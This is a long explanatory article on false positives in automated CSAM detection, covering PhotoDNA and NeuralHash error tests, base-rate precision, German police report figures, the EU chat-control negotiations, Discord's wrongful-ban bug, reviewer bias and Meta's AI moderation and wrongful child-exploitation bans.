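PhotoDNA scans accounts for CSAM every day, which NeuralHash never did. PhotoDNA's codes are much longer than NeuralHash's, and Microsoft has not published the distance below which two codes count as a match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel therefore tested two distance thresholds, 150 and 175, the ends of the range that earlier research had recommended as free of false matches.

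| Maximum distance | False matches among 202,599 portraits | Near-identical pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (stricter) | 1 | 24.1% |
| 175 (looser) | 32 | 17.8% |

Both settings produced false matches, and the looser one caught only slightly more true copies. The Leuven researchers found a false match at a distance of 144, whereas the earlier research had found none at 200 or below.

In 2023 the European Commission reported that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate was "no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing", a claim legislators have heard many times. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA. The testimony does not explain the basis for the figure. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA falls short of the claim by many orders of magnitude.

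Whether that is right depends on what the 50 billion counts. If it counts comparisons between two pictures, one false match in 20.5 billion comparisons at the stricter setting does not contradict it, because a single match could be chance. The looser setting produced one false match per 640 million comparisons, about 80 times the rate of one in 50 billion.

But Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid originally set the figure in 2008 as a requirement per image, which is also how most people would understand it. Microsoft scanned over 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024, according to its *CY2024 EU CSAM Interim Regulatory Report*. At one error per 50 billion images, it would see a false match about once every five years. Against a list of half a million portraits, even the stricter setting would wrongly match about 24 portraits in every million. That estimate rests on a single false match and on unusually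 similar pictures, so it doesn't measure Microsoft's actual error rate. But it does show that nobody should rely on the 50 billion figure for photos of people until someone publishes a test that supports it.

Microsoft has begun discussing the weaknesses with the researchers who found them. The researchers say their results are accurate for the version of PhotoDNA now in use.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection reasonably argues that a false match is not in itself a reason to stop scanning. It points out that radar guns and drug-sniffing dogs also make mistakes, and that the usual response is to add procedures that keep those mistakes from harming innocent people. Apple's threshold was such a procedure, but Apple calculated it from an error rate, which applies only to the kind of data used to measure it. Finding three false matches in 100 million unspecified photos did not establish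 how NeuralHash would perform on faces. A company that scans family photos has to measure its errors on family photos before it can know how many matches to require or how many flags its reviewers will have to check.

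## How often are flags wrong?

Suppose a service scans a billion images, of which 1,000 are illegal, and its detector finds 900 of them. If the detector also flags 0.1% of the innocent images, it adds about a million false flags. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 900 out of about 1,000,900, or 0.09%. Reviewers would open about 1,100 innocent images for every illegal one they found.

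If the detector instead flags one innocent image in ten million, it adds only about 100 false flags, and precision rises to 90%.

| False-positive rate | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 99.9% |

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of illegal images that the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then

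precision = *bt* ÷ (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When illegal images are rare, 1 − *b* is almost exactly 1, so most flags are right only if the false-positive rate *f* is smaller than *bt*, the share of all images that are illegal and get flagged. Here *bt* is 0.9 in a million, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% is more than a thousand times too high.

Outsiders rarely have these three numbers for a real service. Most of the figures they have come from a later stage, when police sort the reports they receive.

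### What the official figures count

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) receives the NCMEC reports that concern Germany and checks whether each one describes something criminal under German law. In 2024 it received 205,728 reports, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant, according to a press release by the interior ministry, the BKA and the government's commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The other 99,375, or 48%, were not. A Bundestag paper gives 89,336 relevant reports for 2023, just under half of that year's total.

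The proportion has changed little since. In June 2026, André Meister reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, that the BKA was still getting more than 500 reports a day and that about half were not criminally relevant.

The number of cases is far smaller than the number of reports. Heise online's *Sexual abuse* quotes the BKA's president, Holger Münch, as saying that the office passed cases from the 2024 reports to state authorities about 16,000 times.

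The table sets these numbers beside others that people cite in arguments about scanning.

| Where and when | Count | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2023 | 180,287 | NCMEC reports that reached the BKA |
| Germany, 2023 | 89,336 | Reports relevant under German criminal law |
| Germany, 2024 | 205,728 | NCMEC reports that reached the BKA |
| Germany, 2024 | 106,353 | Reports relevant under German criminal law |
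| Germany, 2024 | About 16,000 | Cases the BKA passed to state authorities |
| Google, first half of 2022 | More than 1 million | Reports to NCMEC |
| Microsoft, worldwide, 2024 | 9.6 billion | Items scanned |
| EU, July 2021 to early 2023 | Thousands | Children identified, according to the European Commission |

None of these is a false-positive rate, and no two rows of the table can be combined to give one, because that would require the number of innocent items scanned. The German figures cover only the tiny fraction of items that someone reported. Suppose a service scans 9.6 billion items, as Microsoft did in 2024, and sends police 100,000 reports, half of them about innocent items. Its false-positive rate after review would still be only about one in 190,000 innocent items.

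### Why "not criminal" does not mean "wrongly flagged"

Meister calls half the reports false in the heading above the German figures. Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left party member of the Bundestag, used the same word. Some of these reports are false, but a correct flag can also end up in the non-criminal half for several reasons.

Some pictures reported to NCMEC are not criminally relevant in Germany because US and German law differ. Companies report under US law, which covers sexually explicit pictures of anyone under 18. German law does not punish teenagers who make such pictures of each other purely for private use, provided that everyone shown is at least 14 and has consented. Software that flags such a picture has recognised it correctly, and the company may have had to report it, but the BKA would file it as not criminally relevant. US law also requires companies to report "apparent" violations,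 and this vague term may lead them to report pictures that only seem illegal.

NCMEC classes a company's report as a "referral" if it has enough information for police to act on, usually the user's details, the imagery and a possible location. It classes a report as "informational" if it has too little, or if it concerns a viral picture that many people have already reported. An informational report may well concern a real abuse image, so the proportion of such reports measures how useful reports are to police, not how accurate they are.

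Münch's figures also show that a correct report may not lead to a suspect. He said that police identify a suspect from 75% of leads, and that he would expect 95% if internet providers had to store for three months which customer used which IP address. In the other 25% of cases, the police can't find out who was using the connection, which doesn't mean the picture was wrongly flagged.

Repetition also distorts the counts. One person may upload many files, and thousands of people may share the same video. If Münch's 75% applies to the 106,353 relevant reports, about 80,000 of them identified someone, five times the number of cases the BKA passed on. The most likely explanation is that many reports concern the same people. Repetition can also inflate the number of errors if a hash list includes a legal picture that many people share.

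Some people share a real abuse image without meaning to abuse anyone, for instance out of outrage or as a tasteless joke. According to the German press release, many people don't realise that what they are doing may be criminal, especially when they share material on social media. In these cases the flag is accurate and the report may even concern a crime, but police who treat the sender as a likely abuser will be mistaken.

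The German figures also leave out every false positive that a company's reviewer dismissed before it became a report, which can make detectors look more accurate than they are. The BKA's category is only an initial classification.

The German figure of about half is a poor estimate of how often software errs, but it is a fair measure of how often reports expose people's legal files or messages to the police. In 2024, this happened nearly 100,000 times under German law. Part of Vogtschmidt's complaint, which holds even if every flag was technically correct, was that these reports intrude on the intimate lives of minors, the group that scanning is supposed to protect.

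### What companies publish about errors

Google's "extremely low" false-positive rate, Apple's test results and the one-in-50-billion claim for PhotoDNA do not show how likely a given flag is to be wrong.

The EU's interim rules of 2021, which let companies scan private messages, required them to report each year the number and ratio of false positives from each technology. Five companies scan under these rules: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, used their reports for an evaluation in 2023 and a second one, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025).

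Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report* quotes the Commission's admission, in its second evaluation, that the "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate. Breyer adds that the Commission could not link scanning to convictions and found significant error rates in some technologies. He is a former member of the European Parliament who has campaigned against the scanning for years, and his summary is hostile. But the admission he quotes is credible because the Commission wants the scanning to continue and had reason to present the data favorably.

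A published "error rate" may mean the share of flags that are wrong or the share of innocent images that are flagged. In the billion-image example, a 1% error rate would mean about nine false flags under the first definition and ten million under the second.

How a company learns of its errors matters just as much. If it counts only successful appeals as errors, Google's bans of the two fathers count as correct. That method also misses users who gave up and users who never found out why their accounts had closed.

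Meister asked the Commission for the companies' own submissions in December 2025, and the page for his request, *Provider "reports on the processing of personal data" according to Article 3*, lists it as successful. To judge a detector from such documents, a reader would need to know how many items the company scanned and flagged, how many flags reviewers rejected, how many penalties the company later reversed, and what police concluded. The reader would need separate figures for matches to known images, newly detected images and messages, because a combined average would mostly reflect the easy matches.

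### The case for scanning despite the errors

Supporters of scanning argue that missing an image can leave a child without rescue, and that this outweighs some wrongful flags that someone can later correct. In the better version of the worked example, the service wrongly flags 100 images and finds 900 illegal ones. Many people would accept that trade-off if a reviewer caught most of the 100 mistakes.

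There is evidence that scanning finds victims. Agence Europe's *In derogation of ‘e-Privacy’ directive, a European Commission report demonstrates effectiveness* (2023) reports that the Commission's first evaluation found that thousands of children had been identified in EU countries between July 2021 and early 2023. According to Digital Watch's *EU moves to extend child abuse detection rules*, the Commission also says that reports from platforms have been critical to investigations for more than 15 years. The Bundestag paper attributes a considerable part of Germany's solved cases to NCMEC reports. Although many reports to the BKA were irrelevant, it received more than 100,000 relevant ones in a single year.

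Counts of rescued children leave out another benefit. Victims have to live with knowing that pictures of their abuse are still circulating, and matching known images helps to stop this. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* reports that EU governments, acting through the Council, give this as one of their reasons for voluntary scanning.

There is less evidence on how much of this depends on scanning private messages. The Commission's count of identified children does not show how many police would have found anyway, for example through user reports or undercover work. During the EU negotiations in November 2026, Spain's representative pointed out that Spanish civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. That is a good argument for better detection on TikTok but a weaker one for scanning private messages, since people use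 TikTok mainly to watch public videos.

Europe's legal basis for scanning messages expired on 3 April 2026. The BKA had warned of a "drastic decline" in reports, but the monthly numbers Meister obtained fell only slightly. The BKA told him that the numbers regularly fluctuate and that it could not establish a connection with the lapse. He concludes that the scanning law is unnecessary.

But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning, and Meister writes that they relied on other legal grounds, such as their own terms of service. The reports continued because the companies were still scanning. This undermines the BKA's forecast, but it doesn't show what would happen to investigations if companies stopped scanning, or whether a court would accept their other legal grounds.

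### The privacy critics' answer

In an open letter on 1 December 2026, nearly 600 computer security and privacy researchers urged the EU to drop indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The German Bar Association argues that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful just because companies carry it out voluntarily. It wants each search of private messages to require a judge's order, based on concrete suspicion against a named person, and to look only for known abuse images. It also worries about messages between lawyers and their clients (Markus Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*).

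These arguments are about rights, so they would apply even to a perfect detector. But the critics can also argue from base rates. Suppose the poor detector from the start of this section, with its false-positive rate of 0.1%, scans only a million images in suspects' accounts, and 1% of these are illegal. It finds 9,000 of the 10,000 illegal images and wrongly flags 990 of the others. Its precision is 90%, the same as if it scanned everyone with a false-positive rate 10,000 times lower. Requiring suspicion before scanning therefore raises precision more than any plausible improvement in software would.

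Targeted searches require an existing suspicion, so they would miss someone who shares abuse images in private messages and whom nobody has reported. Supporters of broad scanning say it finds this kind of offender, and critics have no full substitute. Critics can reply that the state should have to show how many such offenders scanning catches before it allows everyone's messages to be scanned. The Commission's own evaluation could not show this.

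The error rate may differ by type of detection. Matching known images is the most accurate, and the Internet Watch Foundation defends it as effective and protective of privacy. Classifiers that look for new images probably err more often. Detecting grooming, where an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, is harder still, because software has to infer intention from conversation. Yet new images and grooming are more likely to lead police to a child who is being abused now, whereas a known image may be many years old. The types of detection with the largest potential benefit therefore probably have the highest error rates, and the published evidence on victims does not separate the three types. Until it does, the case for scanning is strongest for known images.

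### The EU rules in December 2026

The dispute over these types of detection is now holding up a permanent EU law. An older privacy directive forbids companies to monitor messages without users' consent. In 2021 the EU made a temporary exception for companies that wanted to look for child abuse, and later extended it to April 2026. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy directive derogation fail* (2026) reports that talks on another extension collapsed on 16 March 2026 because the Parliament insisted on changing the exception's scope. As a result, the exception lapsed on 3 April.

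The gap lasted until the summer. The Parliament adopted its amendments on 9 July (European Parliament, *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive*, 2026), and the member states gave final approval on 23 July. The new interim regulation, 2026/1881, allows voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028. It covers grooming as well as images (CADE, *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*). It does not apply to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) lists WhatsApp and Signal as exempt.

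The EU has been working on the permanent law, which critics call "Chat Control", since the Commission proposed it in 2022. The original proposal would have let authorities order scanning even of encrypted messages. By mid-2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community that draws on leaked documents.

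EU governments and the European Parliament still disagree about who may be scanned and for what. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, at least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Several others would leave out grooming, and some want known images only. France and Hungary call grooming a red line. The Parliament wants searches limited to known material and particular users, with approval in advance. Tomas Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that a judge would give this approval, and that the Council was considering bypassing the Parliament's negotiating team.

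The exclusion of encrypted messages is also at risk. Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning, Reuter reports, citing a document leaked on 1 December. The German Bar Association fears that companies could then scan messages on users' devices before encrypting them. Another idea under discussion is to keep voluntary scanning and add broader orders obliging companies to scan. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called this "ridiculous" as a compromise because the Parliament had asked for targeted searches instead of mass scanning.

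The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss their position, and that afternoon Reuter said important points were still unsettled. The next round of talks with the Parliament, meant to be the last, is due on 8 December. If those talks fail, companies can continue scanning unencrypted messages under the interim regulation until April 2028.

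## Does human review catch wrong flags?

Companies that scan for CSAM usually respond to concerns about false matches by saying that people check them. Discord, a chat service, said this in July 2026 while apologising for about 8,400 wrongful bans. Its reviewers had correctly cleared the pictures, but the users had stayed banned.

### The Discord bans

Discord checks every uploaded image against databases of known abuse images, as it explains in *Our Approach to Delivering a Positive User Experience*. It also uses a model to look for new abuse images by measuring how closely an upload resembles known ones. According to Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023), staff review everything except exact PhotoDNA matches. If they confirm that an image is CSAM, Discord removes it, bans the user permanently and reports the case to NCMEC.

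In May 2026, a bug began to interfere with this process. Discord described it in a thread on X, which the forum user donn (2026) reposted in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*.

| Step | What Discord intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Software flags pictures that resemble known harmful material | It also flagged chessboards, Minecraft inventories and other harmless pictures |
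| Waiting for review | Discord pauses the user's uploads | The bug banned the account |
| Review | Staff check the picture before Discord acts against the user | Staff cleared the picture, but the ban was already in force |
| After clearance | The user can upload again | The same bug kept the ban in place |

Discord blamed the false flags on "similarity matching", which could mean either PhotoDNA or the newer model. The forum post's title gives the cause as a "neural hash collision", but Discord did not say that in its thread.

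Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, attributed only about 200 of the wrongful bans to grid-like images, in an apology quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026). Those bans all happened on a single weekend in early July. The other 8,000 or so, going back to May, were over "other benign images". If Discord had only taught its software to ignore grids, it would have prevented about 2% of the bans. Most coverage still concentrated on grids, and Dellinger's *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (2026) attributes all of the bans to pictures such as chessboards and game inventories.

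Users noticed the bug before Discord did. One user, tallcowyt, wrote on X that Discord had permanently suspended an account after mistaking a Minecraft screenshot for CSAM. Discord acknowledged the fault on July 7, after a weekend of complaints, and said it had unbanned everyone. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that a community note under Discord's post on X disputes this. The bug hit roughly one in 24,000 of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, and some may have been locked out for two months.

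So Discord's reviewers looked at a flagged picture and overruled the software thousands of times. That is good evidence that people can catch false matches when the picture is plainly harmless. But it is little help in estimating how often they fail, because Discord counted only accounts its staff had cleared. If a reviewer wrongly confirmed a flag, Discord would have recorded the ban as correct.

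### What makes reviewers err

Reviewers open a file because software has flagged it, and people tend to lean towards a verdict they have just seen. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) shows how strong this tendency can be. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

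Reading a mammogram is much harder than telling a chessboard from a child, so these percentages don't apply to CSAM reviewers. An earlier verdict probably sways reviewers most when a picture is hard to judge, such as one of someone who could be 17 or 22. One remedy is to hide earlier verdicts, as one of the hash databases does with its three reviewers. A company could measure the effect by mixing harmless pictures into the queue as if the software had flagged them, and counting how many its reviewers confirm.

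The fullest account of how companies handle flags is *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a Stanford Internet Observatory study by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024). They interviewed 66 people, including 15 current or former employees of online platforms and eight NCMEC employees, and spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters. About a quarter of the people they approached agreed to talk. All the participating platforms made at least some effort against CSAM, so practice elsewhere may well be worse.

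One interviewee described a company that switched on PhotoDNA and, within 90 minutes, had more flags than its small moderation team could review in eight months. Many of the flags were false. A team with that backlog will be tempted to rush its reviews or to report files without opening them.

Another platform sent NCMEC many unreviewed files that its AI tool had wrongly classed as CSAM. NCMEC wrote to the company about it, but so kindly that staff didn't realize how serious the problem was. They investigated only after learning that NCMEC would publicly name the company for poor reports. *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*, by the Tech Coalition, an industry body, describes human reviewers confirming what classifiers flag before anyone reports it. That may be the normal procedure, but not every company has followed it.

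Even a careful reviewer has a reason to confirm a doubtful flag, because the company risks a large fine if it fails to report real CSAM. One police officer told Grossman and colleagues that "a lot" of the reports contain images of adults. Companies can also push reviewers the other way. Meta reportedly trained its moderators to "err on the side of an adult" and was criticized for it in 2022. When the age is unclear, the outcome may depend more on the company's instructions than on what the reviewer sees.

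Other pictures are hard to judge because they don't show why they were taken. US law covers the "lascivious exhibition" of a child's genitals, and courts decide what counts partly by asking whether the image was designed to arouse the viewer. This test separates an ordinary photo of a baby in the bath from a similar photo made for sexual purposes. Platforms often give their moderators no specific guidelines for applying the term. Google's reviewers faced a version of this problem with Mark's photos, and a second reviewer with the same files would have too.

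Reviewers also rarely find out when they were wrong. NCMEC has a form in which police can record what became of a report, but few officers fill it in. Some companies get so little feedback that they treat later legal demands from police as a rough sign that someone is investigating. Without knowing the outcomes, a company can't tell its reviewers which kinds of pictures they keep misjudging.

### The cost of looking

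Reviewing abuse images harms reviewers, so many companies choose not to open files that match known images. An employee at one such platform told Grossman and colleagues that the company regards every viewing as "an independent harm to a child", and that repeated exposure "burns out the people with expertise". Some companies send reviewers only the files that software ranks as the worst, so each reviewer sees less material, but what they see is more disturbing.

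Employers offer counselling, rotate staff or show images in black and white. These measures can make reviews less accurate. For example, a black-and-white display would hide the redness of a rash, one of the signs that Google's reviewers looked for in Mark's photos.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar and co-author of the Stanford study, argues that having people review every flag would be impractical. In *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit for Reporting “CSAM” That Wasn’t*, she writes that even Meta, which submitted 85% of the nearly 36 million reports in 2023, would need a huge number of extra moderators.

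Meta's share is about 30 million reports, which would take 500,000 hours to review at one minute each. If a reviewer can stand two hours of this work a day for 230 days a year, Meta would need roughly 1,100 reviewers, plus more for the flags that turn out to be wrong and for reports with several files. That would be a large and miserable operation, but a company of Meta's size could probably manage it. Pfefferkorn's argument is stronger for small platforms, such as the one with eight months of work after an hour and a half of scanning. It is stronger still when it concerns the harm to reviewers, which money only partly solves.

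The calculation also assumes that every match needs a new review. A company could review only the riskier matches, such as loose perceptual matches and matches to entries that nobody has confirmed as CSAM, and skip exact copies of well-checked images. Discord's stated policy is close to this.

### Why US police need to know who looked

In US criminal cases, whether police need a warrant to open a customer's file can depend on whether a company employee opened it first. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If an employee has already opened the file, police may open it without a warrant because they are only repeating a private search. If they go further than the company did, they generally need a warrant, and a court may throw out evidence they found without one.

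In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit applied this rule to files that Google had reported automatically. Google's software had matched them to pictures its staff had seen before, but nobody at Google had opened Wilson's copies. The court held that police needed a warrant to open them. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Law that technology companies' systems "cannot automate away the requirements of the Constitution" (*Google-Flagged Child Porn Case Shows Court Split on Privacy*). The San Diego task force in the case now gets a warrant before anyone views automatically flagged images.

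Appeals courts remain split on this, and the Eleventh Circuit took the opposite view in Brillhart (2026). The disagreement is about how far to trust a hash. If a match reliably means "the same picture", an officer who opens the file learns nothing that the company's reviewer did not already know, but the officer may be the first person to see a stranger's private photo if the match could be wrong.

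NCMEC faces the same restriction, although it is a private nonprofit. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit ruled that NCMEC counts as a governmental body or an agent of one. As a result, NCMEC won't open a reported file unless the reporting company indicates that someone there viewed it or that it was public.

Companies give this information by ticking a box labelled "File Viewed by Company" on the report form. At the Stanford researchers' request, NCMEC counted how often companies had ticked it in 2023. Its figures cover 591,917 reports that it sent to Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which are specialist US police units. Each report had at least one file attached and enough information for police to act on.

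| Files the company marked as viewed or public | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 304,435 | 51% |
| Some of them | 50,031 | 8% |
| None of them | 237,451 | 40% |

The 40% includes some reports that staff did check, because some companies review files but have never set up their systems to tick the box. At one platform, moderators stop watching a video as soon as they see abuse, so the company leaves the box empty because the form asks about the file's "entire contents". Some companies make the opposite error and tick the box when a file merely matches one that an employee viewed earlier, possibly years before. Police therefore can't rely on a tick either, and cautious investigators get a warrant whether or not the box is ticked.

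Leaving the human-review box empty slows the search for real abusers. Child safety experts told AOL that investigations stall for up to several weeks, and that evidence can disappear in the meantime. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (2024) calls on the Supreme Court to settle whether a hash match can replace human review.

An empty box can also harm someone whom software has wrongly flagged. NCMEC's staff might have recognised the picture as harmless, but they can't open it, so the report may reach the police before anyone has looked at the picture. A warrant does little to protect that person's privacy, because the judge usually decides whether the match justifies a search before anyone has checked it. The Ackerman court predicted that police "will struggle not at all" to get warrants in such cases.

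A report that wrongly says a person viewed an image can be worse than one that leaves the question blank, as William Lawshe's case suggests. Synchronoss's report stated that someone at the company had looked at the picture that led to his arrest, but Lawshe says nobody had. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him.

He settled his lawsuit against Verizon and Synchronoss in January 2026, so the case will not establish who was right. On February 2 the judge vacated the 2025 order, so its ruling that the legal shield covers only the reports the statute requires no longer has any force. Pfefferkorn welcomed this because she feared that companies facing lawsuits over individual reports might stop scanning altogether.

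She also asks why the police arrested Lawshe if, as he alleges, one glance would have shown that the pictures were of adults. Either the pictures were harder to judge than he claims, or the officers trusted the report over their own judgment, or nobody looked properly at that stage either. In any of these cases, a quick look by someone at Synchronoss might not have prevented the arrest. The company could still have reported that it had not viewed the file, so that police would at least have known they needed to check it themselves.

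### Meta's claim that AI makes fewer mistakes

Unlike most of its critics, Meta has chosen to rely less on human reviewers. In March 2026, it announced that AI would play a larger role in deciding which accounts break its rules and in handling appeals. Months later, it laid off thousands of employees, including some who had done this work (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI is deleting accounts*, drawing on The New York Times).

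Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said Meta's older tools had banned the five accounts The New York Times had asked about. If so, the five bans are not evidence against the new tools.

The claim is plausible, since tired people with a backlog make many mistakes. But a mistake could mean that a moderator bans an innocent user or misses a guilty one, and a single figure may combine the two. Suppose staff and AI each judge the same 1,000 accounts, of which 270 break the rules.

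| | Human staff | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 230 | 253 |
| Violations missed | 40 | 17 |
| Innocent users banned | 60 | 70 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 87 |

In this invented example, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes and catches 10% more violations, as Meta says, yet it bans 17% more innocent people. Nothing suggests that these are Meta's real numbers. The example shows only that both halves of Meta's claim can be true while the AI bans more innocent people.

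The comparison also depends on how Meta identifies mistakes. If it counts successful appeals, and AI decides the appeals, a tool that repeats its error on appeal will look more accurate than one that corrects it. The choice of cases could distort the comparison too. Companies often leave easy cases to software and send difficult ones to people, who will then have the higher error rate even if they are better at the job.

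A fair test would start with a random sample of accounts that Meta's systems had flagged. Staff and AI would judge the same accounts without seeing each other's answers. Outside experts, given time and the account holder's explanation, would then decide which answers were right without knowing who had given them. Meta would publish figures for wrongful bans and missed violations separately for each type of offence. Child exploitation especially needs its own figures, because the accusation does unusual damage and an average made up mostly of spam and fraud cases could hide a poor result.

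If staff err in 10% of cases and AI errs in 8.7%, which is 13% fewer errors, a test needs about 8,000 cases from each to detect the difference reliably. It needs fewer if both judge the same accounts. Meta makes enough decisions to collect a sample of this size easily.

The test should also include a third arrangement, in which staff check the AI's decisions before Meta closes an account. Even if AI beats people on average, the two may make different mistakes, so a person could still catch some of the AI's, as Discord's reviewers did thousands of times. If staff mostly agree with whatever the AI decides, as the radiologists tended to, their review adds little and Meta's case for dropping it becomes much stronger.

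### Errors that another look won't fix

When an innocent picture matches an abuse image that looks nothing like it, a reviewer who opens the file should catch the error. Even a hurried review is probably the best protection available against such collisions. Review can also catch a legal picture that was added to a hash list by mistake, but only if the company opens files that match known entries. Many companies don't, so their reviewers never see the files that would reveal the bad entry.

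Review is much less dependable when the person's age is uncertain or when the judgment depends on why the picture was taken. Adding reviewers helps catch careless mistakes, but reviewers who all lack the same fact will tend to make the same error. A company would do better to ask the user for an explanation before closing the account, at least when the picture is new and nothing else suggests abuse. Some guilty users would lie, and the company would still have to report apparent CSAM promptly, but the reporting duty doesn't require it to delete a user's email and family photos before hearing from them.

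Reviewers also cannot correct errors that happen after the review. At Discord, reviewers correctly cleared the pictures, but the software that should have acted on their decisions was broken, so the owners were still banned. More careful review would not have prevented this. To find that kind of fault, a company has to compare its reviewers' decisions with the status of the accounts. For example, it could count each day how many users staff had cleared but were still banned. That number should be close to zero, and at Discord it would have started climbing in May.

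## What could people wrongly banned by Meta do about it?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has handled disputed bans one account at a time, whereas Discord admitted its mistake and unbanned everyone affected at once. Several people Meta accused of child sexual exploitation in 2025 got their accounts back only after a journalist asked about them. Banned users have more rights in the European Union than in the United States, but Meta has rarely cooperated with the outside bodies that are supposed to review its bans.

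### The child-exploitation bans of 2025

On 4 June 2025, Meta suspended the Instagram account of a man from Aberdeen whom the BBC calls David, saying he had broken its rules on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity. He appealed the same day, but Meta then permanently disabled the account, along with his Facebook and Messenger accounts, according to the BBC report copied in Muffett (2025), *Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules*.

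Meta had told David and two other people in that report that their bans were permanent. Another copy of the report, The Announcer GH's *Instagram wrongly accuses some users of breaching child sex abuse rules*, adds that Meta reinstated all three shortly after journalists raised their cases.

The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, a follow-up from later that summer, describes two more cases. Lucia, a 21-year-old in Austin, Texas, lost her account for just over two weeks under the same rule. Meta never told her which post had broken it. She wondered whether its software had misclassified her and a friend, also 21, as children because they were wearing bikini tops in a photo. She appealed, and Meta restored the account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case, without explaining why.

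Meta banned Ryan, a former teacher from London, in May, and he spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Meta restored the account and wrote to him, "We're sorry we've got this wrong." The BBC then asked Meta's press office about him, and within hours Meta had banned him from Instagram again and from Facebook for the first time. He got Facebook back two days later but was still locked out of Instagram when the BBC published his story.

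Meta has not explained the second ban. Perhaps its staff reopened the account without removing whatever signal had led the software to close it, so the software closed it again.

In California, Natalia, a nurse in a children's intensive care unit, received the same accusation on 2 July. She and her boyfriend could not reach anyone at Meta. She told a local television station that she had contacted it because she "was desperate". The station's report is in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures.

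### How many people did Meta wrongly ban?

In June 2025, Meta acknowledged that it had banned some Facebook Groups by mistake, but it denied any wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. It did not comment to the BBC on Lucia's or Ryan's case. The figures people cite to dispute Meta's denial measure different things.

| What was counted | Number | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Child-exploitation bans in the two BBC reports that Meta reversed | 5 | Meta changed its mind, though it later banned Ryan again |
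| People who contacted the BBC | More than 500 | Complaints about bans, under several rules |
| Signatures on a petition in 2025 | More than 36,000 | Support for the claim that Meta bans people falsely |
| Signatures on a petition by July 2026 | More than 60,000 | Support for clear reasons and human review of appeals |
| Accounts Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed over sexualised comments and imagery involving children | 635,000 | The size of one crackdown, including any mistakes |

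Five reversals are too few to disprove Meta's denial, and 500 complaints don't settle the question either. If 1% of the 635,000 removals were mistakes, Meta wrongly banned 6,350 accounts, more than ten times the number of people who wrote to the BBC. A 1% error rate might look good in a company report, but it would still mean thousands of very serious false accusations. Meta could answer the question by publishing how many child-exploitation bans it reverses.

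### Bans in 2026

The complaints continued, although most of the cases that reporters described in 2026 concerned other rules or no stated rule at all.

| User | Rule Meta cited | Could they reach a person? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY | Child exploitation | She messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn, without success | Meta restored the accounts after The New York Times stepped in |
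| Camille Hanson, who teaches English online from Portugal | Fraud and deception | No, an automated system handled her appeal | Meta refused the appeal after a week and allowed no other |
| Jasmine Ault, Toronto | None named | Only chatbots | Meta closed her appeal within minutes |
| Ann Austin, founder of the Hamburg arts platform PRAZZLE Arts | None named | Once, through a paid subscription | Meta made the ban permanent after a few months |

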